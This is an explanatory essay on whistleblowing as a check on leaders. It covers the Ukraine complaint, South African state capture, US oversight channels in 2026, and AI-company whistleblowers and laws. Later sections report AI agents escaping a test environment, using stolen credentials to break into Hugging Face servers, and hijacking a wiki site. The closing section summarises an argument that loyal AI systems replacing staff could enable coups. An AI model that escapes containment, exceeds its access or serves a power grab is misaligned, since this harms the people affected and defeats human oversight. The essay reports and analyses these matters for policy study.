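An intelligence officer who had not been on the call pieced the story together from several colleagues' accounts and filed a complaint with the intelligence agencies' inspector general on 12 August. The inspector general, Michael Atkinson, found it credible and urgent. By law, the acting Director of National Intelligence had seven days to pass the complaint to Congress, but he withheld it after the Justice Department advised that the law did not apply. Atkinson told the intelligence committees on 9 September that a complaint existed, and Trump released the aid two days later.

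Trump may have released the money because he feared the complaint, since the *New York Times* later reported that his lawyers had told him about it in late August. But senators from both parties were also pressing him to release the money, and a news story had already revealed the delay, so it is unclear from the timing alone which pressure mattered. Zelensky never announced the investigations.

The Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, concluded in January 2020 that withholding the military aid broke the law on spending money Congress has approved. The administration disagreed. The House of Representatives impeached Trump over the affair, and the Senate acquitted him. He removed Vindman from the White House staff two days after the acquittal, and in April he dismissed Atkinson, the official who had made the legal channel work. According to the Center on Budget and Policy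 Priorities' *Trump Administration’s Undercutting of Oversight Hurts Taxpayers and Beneficiaries*, Trump removed five permanent or acting inspectors general in early 2020, apparently in retaliation for critical reports or to stop unwanted investigations.

### State capture in South Africa

Jacob Zuma, South Africa's president from 2009, was close to the Guptas, a family of businessmen who wanted government contracts. In 2010 Themba Maseko, the head of government communications, refused to steer state advertising to their newspaper and soon lost his post. Maseko first spoke publicly about this in 2016, after the deputy finance minister, Mcebisi Jonas, announced that the Guptas had offered to make him finance minister. Jonas later testified that one of the Gupta brothers had also offered him 600 million rand, then about $44 million, and threatened to kill him if he talked about the meeting.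 The Guptas and Zuma denied wrongdoing.

Zuma had influence over the prosecution service and the police, but not over the Public Protector. This ombudsman serves a single seven-year term and can be removed only by a two-thirds vote of parliament. Thuli Madonsela, who held the post in 2016, investigated the allegations. Zuma went to court to delay her report, then dropped the case. Madonsela ordered a judicial inquiry and, because Zuma was a suspect, required the chief justice to choose the judge. Zuma also challenged this order in court and lost.

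In 2017, journalists published a large collection of the Guptas' emails that two anonymous whistleblowers had supplied. Zuma's own party forced him out in February 2018. The inquiry, led by Raymond Zondo, took evidence for more than three years and concluded that Zuma had helped the Guptas take control of parts of the state. Zuma went to prison in 2021 for refusing to testify, not for helping the Guptas, and the Gupta brothers had left the country.

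Zuma dismissed Jonas and the finance minister in March 2017, a year after Jonas had spoken out, so the disclosures did not quickly restrain him. They eventually succeeded because Madonsela could investigate without his consent. That independence also depends on who holds the office. Parliament removed her successor in 2023 for misconduct and incompetence.

### Fear of disclosure before the act

These four cases mostly show what happened after a disclosure. The clearest American evidence that fear of disclosure changed a president's decision beforehand comes from 1970. Tom Charles Huston, a White House aide, drew up a plan to let intelligence agencies open letters and burgle homes and offices in search of domestic radicals. He warned that burglary was illegal and would be embarrassing if exposed. Nixon approved the plan, but Huston signed the memo ordering it.

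J. Edgar Hoover, the director of the FBI, objected to the plan to open mail, writing that it was illegal and that word would probably reach the press through the Post Office. He recognised that the plan depended on postal workers whom nobody in the White House had chosen. Attorney General John Mitchell took up the matter with Nixon, who withdrew his approval within days. When the Church Committee, a Senate inquiry into the intelligence agencies, questioned Nixon in writing in 1976, he recalled Mitchell advising him that the risk of disclosure outweighed the likely benefit.

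Fear of disclosure also influenced Bush in March 2004. Goldsmith and the acting attorney general, James Comey, had concluded that part of the NSA's secret surveillance was unlawful. Bush renewed it without the Justice Department's approval, and Comey, the FBI director and other officials prepared to resign. In his memoir *Decision Points* (2010), Bush recalls thinking of the resignations under Nixon and of the "media firestorm" that would expose the programmes. He backed down, and the NSA stopped collecting internet records in bulk. The collection resumed four months later with an order from the secret court. The officials had not threatened to disclose the surveillance, but a mass resignation would have shown outsiders that something was wrong.

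In other cases, leaders who feared disclosure acted anyway and hid what they were doing. In 1971, a year after Nixon dropped the Huston plan, his aide John Ehrlichman approved a secret search for the psychiatric files of Daniel Ellsberg, who had leaked a classified history of the Vietnam War. Ehrlichman wrote that he agreed "if done under your assurance that it is not traceable". The men who burgled the psychiatrist's office belonged to a small unit inside the White House, which did not need Hoover or the Post Office. The CIA opened letters from the 1950s until 1973 without telling Nixon.

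Leaders also destroy records. In November 2005, days after the *Washington Post* revealed the CIA's secret prisons, the head of the agency's clandestine service had staff destroy 92 videotapes, some of which showed brutal interrogations. According to an internal email that later came out in a lawsuit, he thought any trouble over destroying the tapes would be nothing compared with letting the public see them.

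These cases show that leaders sometimes discuss the risk of disclosure and act on it, either by stopping or by telling fewer people. They cannot show how often fear of disclosure works, because they leave out most of the illegal plans that leaders quietly abandoned and the crimes they kept secret. The testimony is also self-interested. Nixon had reason to present himself in 1976 as someone who took good advice, and Hoover may have cared as much about keeping rival agencies off the FBI's territory as about leaks.

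### Channels for American officials

Most US civil servants can report wrongdoing to their agency's inspector general, to Congress or to the Office of Special Counsel, an agency unrelated to the Watergate special prosecutors. The office's annual report for fiscal 2025 describes its procedure. The office decides, usually within 45 days, whether a disclosure is likely enough to be true. If it is, the office refers it to the head of the agency concerned, who must investigate and report back. The office then sends the findings to the president and Congress, along with any comments from the whistleblower.

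In one recent case, mine inspectors revealed that their agency had listed working mines in US Pacific territories as abandoned, which let it skip compulsory inspections and mislead Congress about them. The agency's investigation confirmed this. The procedure suits cases like this, where the agency head has no reason to protect the people responsible. But an agency head who ordered the wrongdoing would receive the complaint and oversee the investigation, and a president who ordered it would receive the final report. Congress also gets a copy of the report, so neither could conceal the matter entirely.

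The office also handles complaints of retaliation. It can negotiate a settlement or take the case to the Merit Systems Protection Board, a tribunal for civil servants. One agency's chief financial officer complained to its leaders, its inspector general and Congress, then lost their security clearance and later their job. The officer received $600,000 in a settlement.

Civil servants may also go to the press if the information is not classified and no statute forbids its release. Robert MacLean, an air marshal, told a reporter in 2003 about plans to cut protection on long flights. His employer dismissed him because its regulations made the information confidential, but the Supreme Court ruled for him in 2015, since a regulation is not a statute.

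Intelligence staff have a separate channel because the ordinary civil service law excludes agencies such as the CIA and NSA. Under a 1998 law, they can take an "urgent concern" to an inspector general, who has 14 days to judge whether it is credible. The head of the agency then has seven days to send it to the congressional intelligence committees. Staff whose complaint does not reach the committees can approach them directly, but they must tell the inspector general and follow the agency's instructions for doing so securely. Someone who answers to the president therefore controls the last step in reaching Congress, as the Ukraine complaint showed.

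Officials who give classified material to the press risk prosecution under the Espionage Act of 1917. The Act covers information about national defence that could harm the United States or help a foreign country. It has no public-interest defence, so a defendant cannot win by showing that the documents revealed a crime, and judges have generally not let juries hear about defendants' motives. At Ellsberg's trial in 1973, the judge would not let him explain why he had copied the documents. He escaped conviction only because the government had burgled his psychiatrist's office and committed other abuses. Daniel Hale, an intelligence analyst who leaked documents about drone strikes, was sentenced to 45 months in prison in 2021. Canada, by contrast, has allowed a limited public-interest defence since 2001.

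### American protections in late 2026

Since January 2025, Trump has replaced many of the officials who receive these reports. In February 2025 he dismissed Hampton Dellinger, the head of the Office of Special Counsel, and then put two cabinet members in charge, one after the other. The Office of Special Counsel's *Senate Confirms Charles Baldis as Special Counsel of OSC* (2026) announced the permanent successor in August. Baldis had been senior counsel to the second of those cabinet members. Trump also dismissed the only Democrat on the Merit Systems Protection Board. FedManager's *Senate Confirms Key Positions at MSPB, OSC, FLRA, and Other Agencies* describes a board with two Republicans, the most the law allows from one party, and an empty third seat.

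The Office of Special Counsel has received far more disclosures, but the number it refers for investigation has barely changed.

| Fiscal year | New disclosures | Referred to agency heads | Referrals as a share of new disclosures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 928 | 27 | 2.9% |
| 2023 | 1,237 | 19 | 1.5% |
| 2024 | 1,757 | 28 | 1.6% |
| 2025 | 2,535 | 23 | 0.9% |

*Congress Must Protect Whistleblowers After a Year of Attacks*, from the advocacy group POGO, argues that politicisation has made staff afraid to report. The record number of disclosures does not obviously fit that claim, although mass dismissals may have given more people a grievance and less to lose. The referral rate is also hard to interpret, since many of the extra disclosures may have been weak. But the office had about 123 staff for 9,820 new cases of all kinds, and according to POGO it has lowered its referral target from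 60 in fiscal 2024 to 20 in fiscal 2026. A leader looking at these numbers would see little sign that more reports lead to more investigations.

Inspectors general have lost more of their independence. The Congressional Research Service's *Statutory Inspectors General in the Federal Government* (2026) describes them as officials meant to be independent and nonpartisan. Congress took up the idea after Watergate (The Washington Times, 2025). In January 2025, Trump dismissed 17 of them without giving Congress the 30 days' notice and detailed reasons that the law requires. A federal judge found it "obvious" that he had broken the law but did not reinstate them (Government Executive, *Fired watchdogs can’t be reinstated despite Trump’s ‘obvious’ law breaking, court decides*, 2025). Back pay remained a possible remedy, according to Law&Crime, but it may be too small a consequence to deter a president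 who wants to remove an inspector general, especially since the government pays it.

In *Undoing Accountability*, a report for the advocacy group Public Citizen, Pasternak counts at least four more dismissals. The inspector general for the US Agency for International Development lost his job one day after warning that staff cuts had weakened checks on humanitarian aid. Inspectors' offices have lost about 12% of their staff since 2024, and most of the new inspectors Trump has appointed had held political or policy posts in his administrations. Officials can also obstruct inspectors without dismissing them. The Department of Homeland Security's inspector general told Congress in early 2026 that the department had cut off or refused access to at least eight databases, and that this was holding up a criminal investigation.

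A complaint from May 2025 shows how slow the intelligence channel can be. It concerned an intercepted conversation in which two foreign intelligence officials reportedly discussed Jared Kushner, Trump's son-in-law. Pasternak reports that the inspector general, a former adviser to Director of National Intelligence Tulsi Gabbard, did not write to the intelligence committees about it until February 2026. The whistleblower's lawyer accused Gabbard of blocking the complaint, which she denied. The inspector general did not consider it an urgent concern, and its credibility is still in dispute, but Congress could not judge either question for itself during the roughly eight months it waited. By comparison, the 2019 Ukraine complaint became public within seven weeks.

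Job protection has weakened most for the civil servants who work closest to leaders. In February 2026 the Office of Personnel Management, which sets employment rules for the civil service, created a category called Schedule Policy/Career for permanent staff who influence policy. The Congressional Research Service's *Schedule Policy/Career* (2026) explains that these employees cannot appeal dismissal to the Merit Systems Protection Board and are not covered by the retaliation rules that the Office of Special Counsel enforces. As the government interprets it, the category can cover anyone who sees or circulates policy proposals that are not yet public. Those people are the most likely to learn of an illegal plan before a leader carries it out.

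The government says retaliation remains forbidden. "The whistleblower protections are there," Scott Kupor, director of the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), said in Bloomberg Government's *Trump Eases Path to Firing Federal Workers in Landmark Rule*. But OPM (2026) confirms that each agency will enforce the ban on its own managers, so an employee who accuses an agency's leaders of retaliation must ask that same agency for help.

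So far the change affects a small part of the workforce. *Trump strips civil service protections from thousands of workers* (Bogardus, 2026) reports that an order in June moved close to 8,000 positions into the new category. Critics expect many more to follow, and several lawsuits are challenging the rule. In October, a group of former Justice Department staff filed a brief in one of these lawsuits. Their account of it, *OPM’s Schedule P/C Rule Would Undermine Federal Employees’ Constitutional Rights* (Justice Connection, 2026), argues that the rule would let the government dismiss career staff for their political beliefs.

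The legal basis for independent watchdogs has also narrowed. On 29 June 2026, the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 in *Trump v. Slaughter* that Congress cannot stop a president from dismissing members of the Federal Trade Commission at will. The majority reasoned that the Constitution gives all executive power to the president, who must be able to control anyone who uses it. The Congressional Research Service expects the ruling to apply to dozens of similar bodies (*Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections*, 2026). The Court did not rule on the Office of Special Counsel or the Merit Systems Protection Board, but both would struggle to argue that a president may not dismiss their leaders at will.

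The Court also left open how far Congress can protect ordinary civil servants. In October, a federal judge in New York rejected the administration's claim that civil service law usurps presidential power, according to Wagner (2026) in *Judge*. CBS News' *Trump's firings of federal officials set stage for next test* reports that an appeals court was due to consider a related question this autumn, in a case about two dismissed immigration judges.

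Secrecy agreements may discourage reports that the law still protects. In August, a watchdog found that the NSA's agreements did not comply with whistleblower law (Wagner, 2026, *Watchdog*). In December, the personnel office finalised a nondisclosure document for the whole government, having changed it from a contract to a certification. Lawyers told Wagner that it would still deter whistleblowers (2026, *OPM finalizes NDA, albeit with concessions*). Few employees will know exactly which disclosures such a document can lawfully forbid, and cautious ones may assume it forbids them all.

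### The dispute over leaking state secrets

When official channels depend on the president, unauthorised leaks become a more important check. Goldsmith, who had fought over the NSA programme while in government, argued in *Power and Constraint* (2012) that journalists, lawyers, inspectors, courts and legislators together watched the modern presidency more closely than ever. A leak often prompts these groups to act. For instance, courts could not rule on the telephone records in an ordinary lawsuit until the public had proof that the programme existed.

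David Pozen, a law professor, argued in *The Leaky Leviathan* (2013) that governments condemn leaks but rarely punish them because leaders benefit from a system in which secrets often get out. Officials plant stories to test ideas or influence opinion. If every unauthorised leak led to a prosecution, readers would know that any unpunished leak had official approval, and planted stories would lose their credibility. Tolerating some unauthorised leaks also reassures the public that the government cannot hide everything. On this view, the risk of disclosure comes partly from leaders' own use and tolerance of leaks, and a president who no longer cared about those benefits could reduce it by prosecuting more leakers.

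The political theorist Rahul Sagar accepts that leaks may be the most effective check on secret abuses, since courts and legislatures depend on the executive for information. But in *Secrets and Leaks* (2013) he argues that leakers and editors are unaccountable too. Nobody elected them, they may have only part of the relevant information, and an anonymous source may be acting on a grudge or promoting a rival policy. Sagar would excuse an unauthorised disclosure only if it reveals an abuse of power, rests on clear evidence, does not disproportionately harm public safety, reveals no more than necessary, and comes from someone willing to be named.

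Felt would fail the last test because he hid his role for more than 30 years and may have resented Nixon for passing him over as director of the FBI. Yet the October 1972 conversation suggests that Nixon's aides would have punished him if they had dared, and he would have been easier to discredit if he had been named. Sagar's concern about anonymity is weaker when documents or other witnesses can confirm the story, as they eventually did in Watergate, than when the public must rely on the source's word.

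Snowden met the last condition within days. His disclosure of the telephone records program also met the first, if the appeals court read the law correctly. But he took a vast number of other documents, including many about surveillance of foreign targets that no American court has found unlawful. His defenders reply that he gave the documents to journalists and asked them to publish only what served the public interest. Moving the decision from one unelected person to several is an improvement, but it does not fully answer Sagar.

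A public-interest defence could make both sides more accountable, because a jury would hear the leaker's reasons and the government would have to explain the harm. The law professor Yochai Benkler proposed one in 2014 for people who expose serious abuses and take care to limit the damage. Critics object that a trial comes too late to undo a harmful leak, and that a sympathetic jury might excuse a reckless one. Without such a defence, however, an official must be willing to go to prison to meet Sagar's last condition, and leaders know that very few people are.

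## Employees of AI companies as whistleblowers

Employees of AI companies seldom risk prison for speaking up, but those who see a serious danger often have no crime to report. A company that tests a powerful model carelessly, for example, may endanger the public without breaking any law. The laws described in earlier sections mostly protect people who disclose a breach of the law, and the reward programmes pay them a share of the penalty. An employee who warns about dangerous but lawful testing may therefore have no protection, and would get no reward because there is no penalty to share.

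### Dangers that are not crimes

In 2024, former OpenAI employees alleged that GPT-4 had reached users in India before the company's safety procedures allowed it. If so, OpenAI broke an internal rule that it was free to change. In Becker's terms, the legal punishment, *f*, was zero, so executives faced no expected legal penalty however likely they were to be found out. The company could still lose customers, staff or political goodwill after a disclosure, but how much it loses depends on how much attention the public pays.

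A more serious case came in July 2026, when a swarm of OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a test environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) conclude in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* that it is unclear whether the law would have protected an employee who saw the risk beforehand and warned a government body, because federal protections for private-sector staff cover only particular kinds of wrongdoing, such as securities fraud.

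Two employees reportedly warned executives months before the break-in that OpenAI was not monitoring its newest models properly during tests, according to a letter from members of Congress that cites the *New York Times* (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*). Executives reportedly replied that the tests had to move fast so that the models could ship on time.

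Few people can judge an AI researcher's warning that a test is unsafe. The warning is a forecast, and competent colleagues may honestly disagree with it, whereas an accountant who sees an invoice for goods that never arrived knows that it is false. A regulator without its own experts will struggle to decide who is right. The need for expertise also reduces the number of potential whistleblowers, and so the chance that anyone reports the danger.

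Pay in shares makes staff even more reluctant to disclose wrongdoing. AI companies pay many employees partly in shares, which can be worth far more than their salaries. An employee with $2 million in shares loses $200,000 if a disclosure lowers the company's value by a tenth, even if nobody retaliates. Consistent with this, the study of New York's tax whistleblower law found that the law had less effect on companies that gave their staff more stock options.

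### OpenAI's non-disparagement agreements

Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticise the company or mention that the agreement existed. Those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher, resigned that April because he had lost confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly as its systems approached human abilities. He refused to sign. Nearly $2 million was at stake, according to Sayidali and colleagues. *OpenAI exodus*, a blog post by Zvi Mowshowitz, puts this at 85% of his family's net worth.

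The news site Vox revealed the agreements in May. OpenAI replied that it had never cancelled anyone's vested shares, which are shares an employee has already earned. That may well be true, but the threat could still have done harm, because in Chassang and Padró i Miquel's model a threat that works never has to be carried out. Sam Altman, the chief executive, said he was embarrassed and had not known about the clause, although Vox then published company documents with similar terms that he had signed.

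OpenAI removed the clause from its exit papers and said it would release former employees from the agreements. The Financial Gazette's *OpenAI employees want protections to speak out on ‘serious risks’ of AI* quotes Jacob Hilton, a former employee, who credited the company for this but warned that staff might still fear "being fired and sued for damages". A promise not to take vested shares also does not protect the shares an employee would have earned by staying.

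In June, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence" (reproduced in VentureBeat's *More OpenAI researchers slam company on safety call for right to warn*). They argued that ordinary whistleblower protection was not enough because it focuses on illegal acts, and many of the risks they worried about were not yet regulated. They asked companies to stop enforcing agreements that ban staff from criticising them over risks, and to let staff raise concerns anonymously with the board, regulators and an independent organisation with relevant expertise. They also wanted protection for staff who made confidential information public after other channels had failed.

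OpenAI did not go that far, but it said it agreed that rigorous debate was crucial and, according to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024), pointed to an anonymous "integrity hotline" and a new safety committee led by board members. These are internal channels, which are least useful when the concern is about a decision by senior executives.

In July 2024, whistleblowers complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission that OpenAI's agreements unlawfully discouraged staff from reporting to regulators. The employees could allege a breach of law because the commission forbids companies to obstruct such reports. But that rule protects reports of securities violations, so it helps an employee worried about an unsafe model only if the company has also misled its investors.

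### The dismissals of October 2026

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information* (Sinkewicz, 2026) summarised the first report, by the *Wall Street Journal*, on 1 October. The company and the researchers disagree about what happened and why.

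In a public statement quoted in CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*, OpenAI said a thorough investigation had found that the three safety researchers it fired violated "clear policies on handling sensitive information". It denied that the dismissals were related to raising safety concerns or speaking out. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*, cites a Bloomberg report that some of the information concerned the architecture of OpenAI's infrastructure. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* describes a suspicion that model designs had leaked to an outside expert.

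A company like OpenAI has good reasons to guard such information, which could help a competitor or a foreign government. The Free Press Journal reports that the dismissals followed the arrest of an OpenAI engineer for allegedly bugging a room where executives met.

The researchers deny sharing confidential information with anyone outside the company. On 8 October they published a letter they had sent to OpenAI's safety oversight groups. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that Korbak was told he was fired over how he had communicated with METR, a nonprofit that OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face break-in. Korbak was the company's technical contact for that investigation and said talking to METR was his job.

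Balesni had been working with other AI companies on a commitment to keep models' reasoning readable to humans. *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch 2026), an opinion article by three people who support whistleblowers, quotes his claim that OpenAI no longer trusted him because he was "speaking too much to third party safety organizations". Wang said that she had accidentally opened an executive's email because of an IT error, and that she had reported it within minutes.

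Both accounts could be partly true. The researchers may have believed their conversations were part of their jobs and still have broken a rule about what they could share. OpenAI has not published the evidence from its investigation, so outsiders cannot tell how clear the rule was, how serious any breach was, or whether the company would have dismissed people in other departments for the same thing.

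On 29 October, 20 House Democrats led by Greg Casar asked OpenAI to promise not to dismiss staff who share safety information. According to Constantin, they called the three "apparent whistleblowers" in their letter and wrote that OpenAI had reportedly dismissed them after checking their personal phones. The company had found disappearing messages switched on in their chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then a researcher at the nonprofit Redwood Research. Disappearing messages could be a sign of concealment, but many people use them for ordinary security. The lawmakers asked what the researchers had shared, with whom, and whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else for raising concerns. They gave the company until 13 November to reply.

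### Whether the dismissals discourage reports

The researchers fear that the dismissals, and what OpenAI told staff about them, have made colleagues afraid to disagree openly about safety. This is plausible even if OpenAI did not retaliate. Colleagues know that three people who talked to outside safety groups lost their jobs, but they cannot tell what the company's motive was. An employee who is unsure which conversations the rules allow will probably have fewer of them.

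But the case cannot show that anyone has kept quiet. The researchers are parties to the dispute, and their letter describes a fear rather than a measured change. Better evidence would be an anonymous survey, or the number of concerns staff raised through OpenAI's hotline before and after the dismissals. Even this evidence would be hard to interpret, because the Hugging Face break-in gave staff more to complain about in the same months.

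The dismissals could also change where people report. Employees who no longer trust informal conversations with outside researchers might say nothing or write to a regulator, which executives may fear more. Nolan reports that by then California's attorney general had sent OpenAI an investigative subpoena about cybersecurity incidents, and the Federal Trade Commission had opened an inquiry into safety practices at OpenAI and Anthropic.

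Similar doubts surround two earlier dismissals at OpenAI. In 2024 the company dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner, officially for leaking information in a document he had shared with outside researchers. By his own account, described in *OpenAI #8* (Mowshowitz, 2024), he had already received a warning for sending the board a memo about weak security, and was told that the memo was why he was being fired rather than warned again. In early 2026, OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive who had opposed the release of erotic content on ChatGPT. KFGO's *At OpenAI, alarm bells came from three different employees this week* reports that the company accused her of discriminating against a male coworker, which she called "absolutely false".

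Three disputed cases do not establish a pattern of retaliation. People whose employers listened to them rarely make the news, and safety researchers can break rules too. But each dispute was about the employer's motive, which a court would have to decide if the employee sued. The result would therefore depend largely on which side has to prove motive, and on whether the law protects that kind of report at all.

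The dismissals provide even less evidence about whether fear of disclosure restrains executives. A different incident is more informative. Nolan writes that OpenAI reportedly knew for months that its agents had hijacked a German wiki site, but disclosed this only after independent researchers found out. At least some staff must have known too, so executives could apparently rely on them to keep a damaging secret for that long.

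### The laws compared

California's SB 53, which came into force in January 2026, was the first American law with whistleblower protections written for frontier AI companies, which develop the most advanced models. New York's RAISE Act, as legislators passed it in 2025, has no whistleblower clause, so employees there rely on the state's general whistleblower law. Employees in Illinois can use the general Illinois Whistleblower Act alongside the state's new AI law, SB 315. The EU's AI Act adopts the protections of the EU whistleblower directive. In Congress, Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025.

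| Source of protection | Who is covered | What they can report | Who can receive the report | Remedy for retaliation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the Act | State attorney general, federal authorities, a supervisor, or a colleague with power to investigate | Lawsuit, court orders and legal costs |
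| New York, general law | Current and former employees and some contractors | A breach of law, or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety | A supervisor or public body, usually after trying to tell the employer | Reinstatement, lost pay and sometimes punitive damages |
| Illinois, general law | Employees | A breach of law, or a substantial and specific danger to employees, public health or safety | A supervisor, director, government agency or court | Reinstatement, lost pay with interest and other damages |
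| EU AI Act and directive | Workers, contractors, shareholders, volunteers and job applicants | A breach of the AI Act, or conduct that defeats its purpose | The company's channel, national authorities or the EU's AI Office; the press in limited cases | Court presumes retaliation; national law sets compensation |
| Proposed US Act | Employees | A breach of federal law, or a substantial and specific danger to public health, public safety or national security | A supervisor, regulator, law enforcement or Congress | Labor Department complaint, then a lawsuit; reinstatement, lost pay and damages |

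#### Who is covered

SB 53 has the narrowest coverage. Winshell reports in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (2025) that late amendments narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards that critics had sought. An early draft covered contractors and unpaid advisers who worked on risk. The final law leaves them out, along with employees whose jobs do not involve safety incidents. A product engineer who notices a dangerous fault may therefore have no protection under SB 53. California's general whistleblower law protects that engineer only if the fault appears to break a law.

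Employees outside safety roles may also notice dangers, so it matters whether whistleblower protections cover them. Suppose 20 people know about a dangerous test, and only the four in safety roles are protected. If each protected employee has a 5% chance of reporting it, each of the others has a 1% chance, and they decide independently, the chance of at least one report is 31%. Protecting all 20 would raise it to 64%.

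Grassley's bill would cover employees in any role. In June 2026, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed almost the same text as an amendment to the annual defence bill. Sayidali and colleagues prefer the amendment because it also covers contractors. AI companies often hire outside specialists to test their models for dangerous abilities, so a law that covers only employees would not protect some of the best-informed witnesses.

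#### Which risks count

Under SB 53, a catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. A warning that agents might break into another company's servers would probably not meet this threshold unless the employee could reasonably expect something much worse to follow. The proposed federal Act requires only a "substantial and specific" danger. Sayidali and colleagues note that US law has used this phrase for government employees for decades, and that courts have not interpreted it as requiring a catastrophe.

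SB 53 partly makes up for its high threshold by making some dangerous conduct illegal. It requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, with fines of up to $1 million for a violation. If a company now released a model before its published procedure allowed, as OpenAI allegedly did in India, a covered employee could report a breach of the Act without having to predict a disaster. But each company writes its own framework, so an executive who fears such reports can make vaguer promises.

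The newer state laws could have a similar effect. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) explains that from January 2027, New York will require large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours. Illinois's SB 315 takes effect at the same time and, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), will require annual independent audits from 2028. A company that ignores these duties breaks state law, and employees in both states are already protected when they report violations of state law.

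The EU goes furthest in making dangerous conduct illegal. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks to the public, so an employee can report a developer that fails to do this for breaking the law. But many of the employees who would know about a breach work in the United States. They could report it to the EU's AI Office, but a European court could probably do little about a dismissal in San Francisco.

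#### Who receives the report

None of the laws in the table generally protects a private conversation with an outside safety organisation, the subject of the October dispute. Charlie Bullock, of the research group LawAI, wrote on social media that he knew of no law protecting such disclosures and that there probably shouldn't be one. In the post, which Nolan quotes, he withheld judgment on whether OpenAI had been right to dismiss the researchers.

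There is a good argument for Bullock's position. A private group has no public duty to keep secrets, and an employee could pass valuable designs to a friend and claim it was a safety report. The signatories of the 2024 letter would answer that few public officials have the expertise to judge these risks, while groups such as METR do. As a compromise, the government could approve certain expert bodies to receive reports and set rules for how they handle confidential material. That would protect employees without letting each one choose whom to trust with the company's secrets.

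The growing use of outside evaluators makes the gap more awkward. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the White House has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. Employees will be expected to talk to these auditors, but Korbak's account suggests they may not know how frankly they can speak. A contract that required the company to let staff answer an auditor's questions and barred it from punishing honest answers would help even before the law changes.

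#### What a wronged employee receives

Under SB 53, as under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, once an employee shows that their report contributed to their dismissal, the company has to justify the dismissal. This would help the employee in a dispute over motive such as the one at OpenAI, but only if they held a role covered by the law and had reported a covered risk to a listed recipient.

Compensation for lost pay may not cover what an AI employee gives up by reporting. Suppose a researcher earns $300,000 a year and would have received $2 million in shares by staying. After 1.4 years out of work, the lost salary is $420,000, or about a sixth of the total loss. A court may count the shares too, but the researcher cannot be sure of that when deciding whether to report.

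Rewards could close that gap in principle, but neither SB 53 nor Grassley's bill offers any. A share of the penalty would not help much under SB 53, because 30% of a $1 million fine is only $300,000, and there is no fine if the danger breaks no law.

Sayidali and colleagues also praise the federal proposals for barring contracts, signed before any dispute arises, that force employees into private arbitration. This matters for deterrence as well as fairness, because private arbitration can compensate one employee without regulators or other staff learning what the company did.

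### What has changed so far

It is too early to measure the effect of these laws on AI companies. SB 53 is less than a year old, the directive's protection has covered breaches of the AI Act only since August 2026, and the AI laws in New York and Illinois have not yet taken effect. The National Whistleblower Center, an American advocacy group, was still campaigning for Grassley's bill in mid-October.

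From 2027, California's attorney general must publish an annual summary of the reports that covered employees make under SB 53. This should be the first official indication of how much staff use the law. Like any count of reports, a low number would be hard to interpret, and it might mean only that few staff hold jobs the law covers.

The clearest change in a company's conduct came from publicity. OpenAI abandoned its non-disparagement clause within days of Vox's report, when no AI-specific law was in force. A year later, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) found that, of the companies it assessed, only OpenAI had published its full whistleblowing policy. These changes concern how OpenAI treats people who speak up, but they are not evidence that its executives have become more cautious about dangerous models.

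Outsiders can sometimes enforce the new laws without a whistleblower. In February 2026 a watchdog group, the Midas Project, accused OpenAI of releasing a coding model without safeguards that its published framework required, which would breach SB 53. OpenAI denied the accusation. The group could make it because the framework and the description of the model were both public. But outsiders usually need an insider's help to check whether a company carried out its own tests as it said it did.

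Hashim and colleagues describe three bills that would let the government block dangerous models without overriding stronger state laws. One of them, a draft now before Congress called the SAFE AI Act, would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before use. An employee worried about a test could then speak to an official who understood it, and whistleblower laws already tend to protect reports to federal authorities. Most of the draft's measures would take effect only 18 months after it became law.

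## What changes when AI systems replace the staff who could report

Whistleblower laws can restrain a leader only if somebody else knows what the leader is doing. If an organisation gives its work to AI agents, which use tools such as email and software to carry out tasks by themselves, far fewer people may need to know.

### The replacement argument

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that advanced AI could let a very small group seize power, even in an established democracy. It starts from the observation that even dictators depend on soldiers, civil servants and workers, who can refuse an order or disclose it. Its examples include officials who defied Nixon over the Watergate special prosecutor, soldiers who refused to help with coups, and company whistleblowers. If AI systems can do these people's work, a leader no longer needs them. If the systems are also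 loyal to the leader rather than to the law, nothing replaces the restraint these people provided.

The argument is about coups and assumes AI that surpasses the best human experts in fields such as weapons development and strategy. Ordinary crime requires much less capable AI. A chief executive who wants to bill a health programme for equipment that never arrived has to replace only the billing clerks, the accountant and whoever checks the deliveries. The argument could therefore apply to fraud well before it applies to coups.

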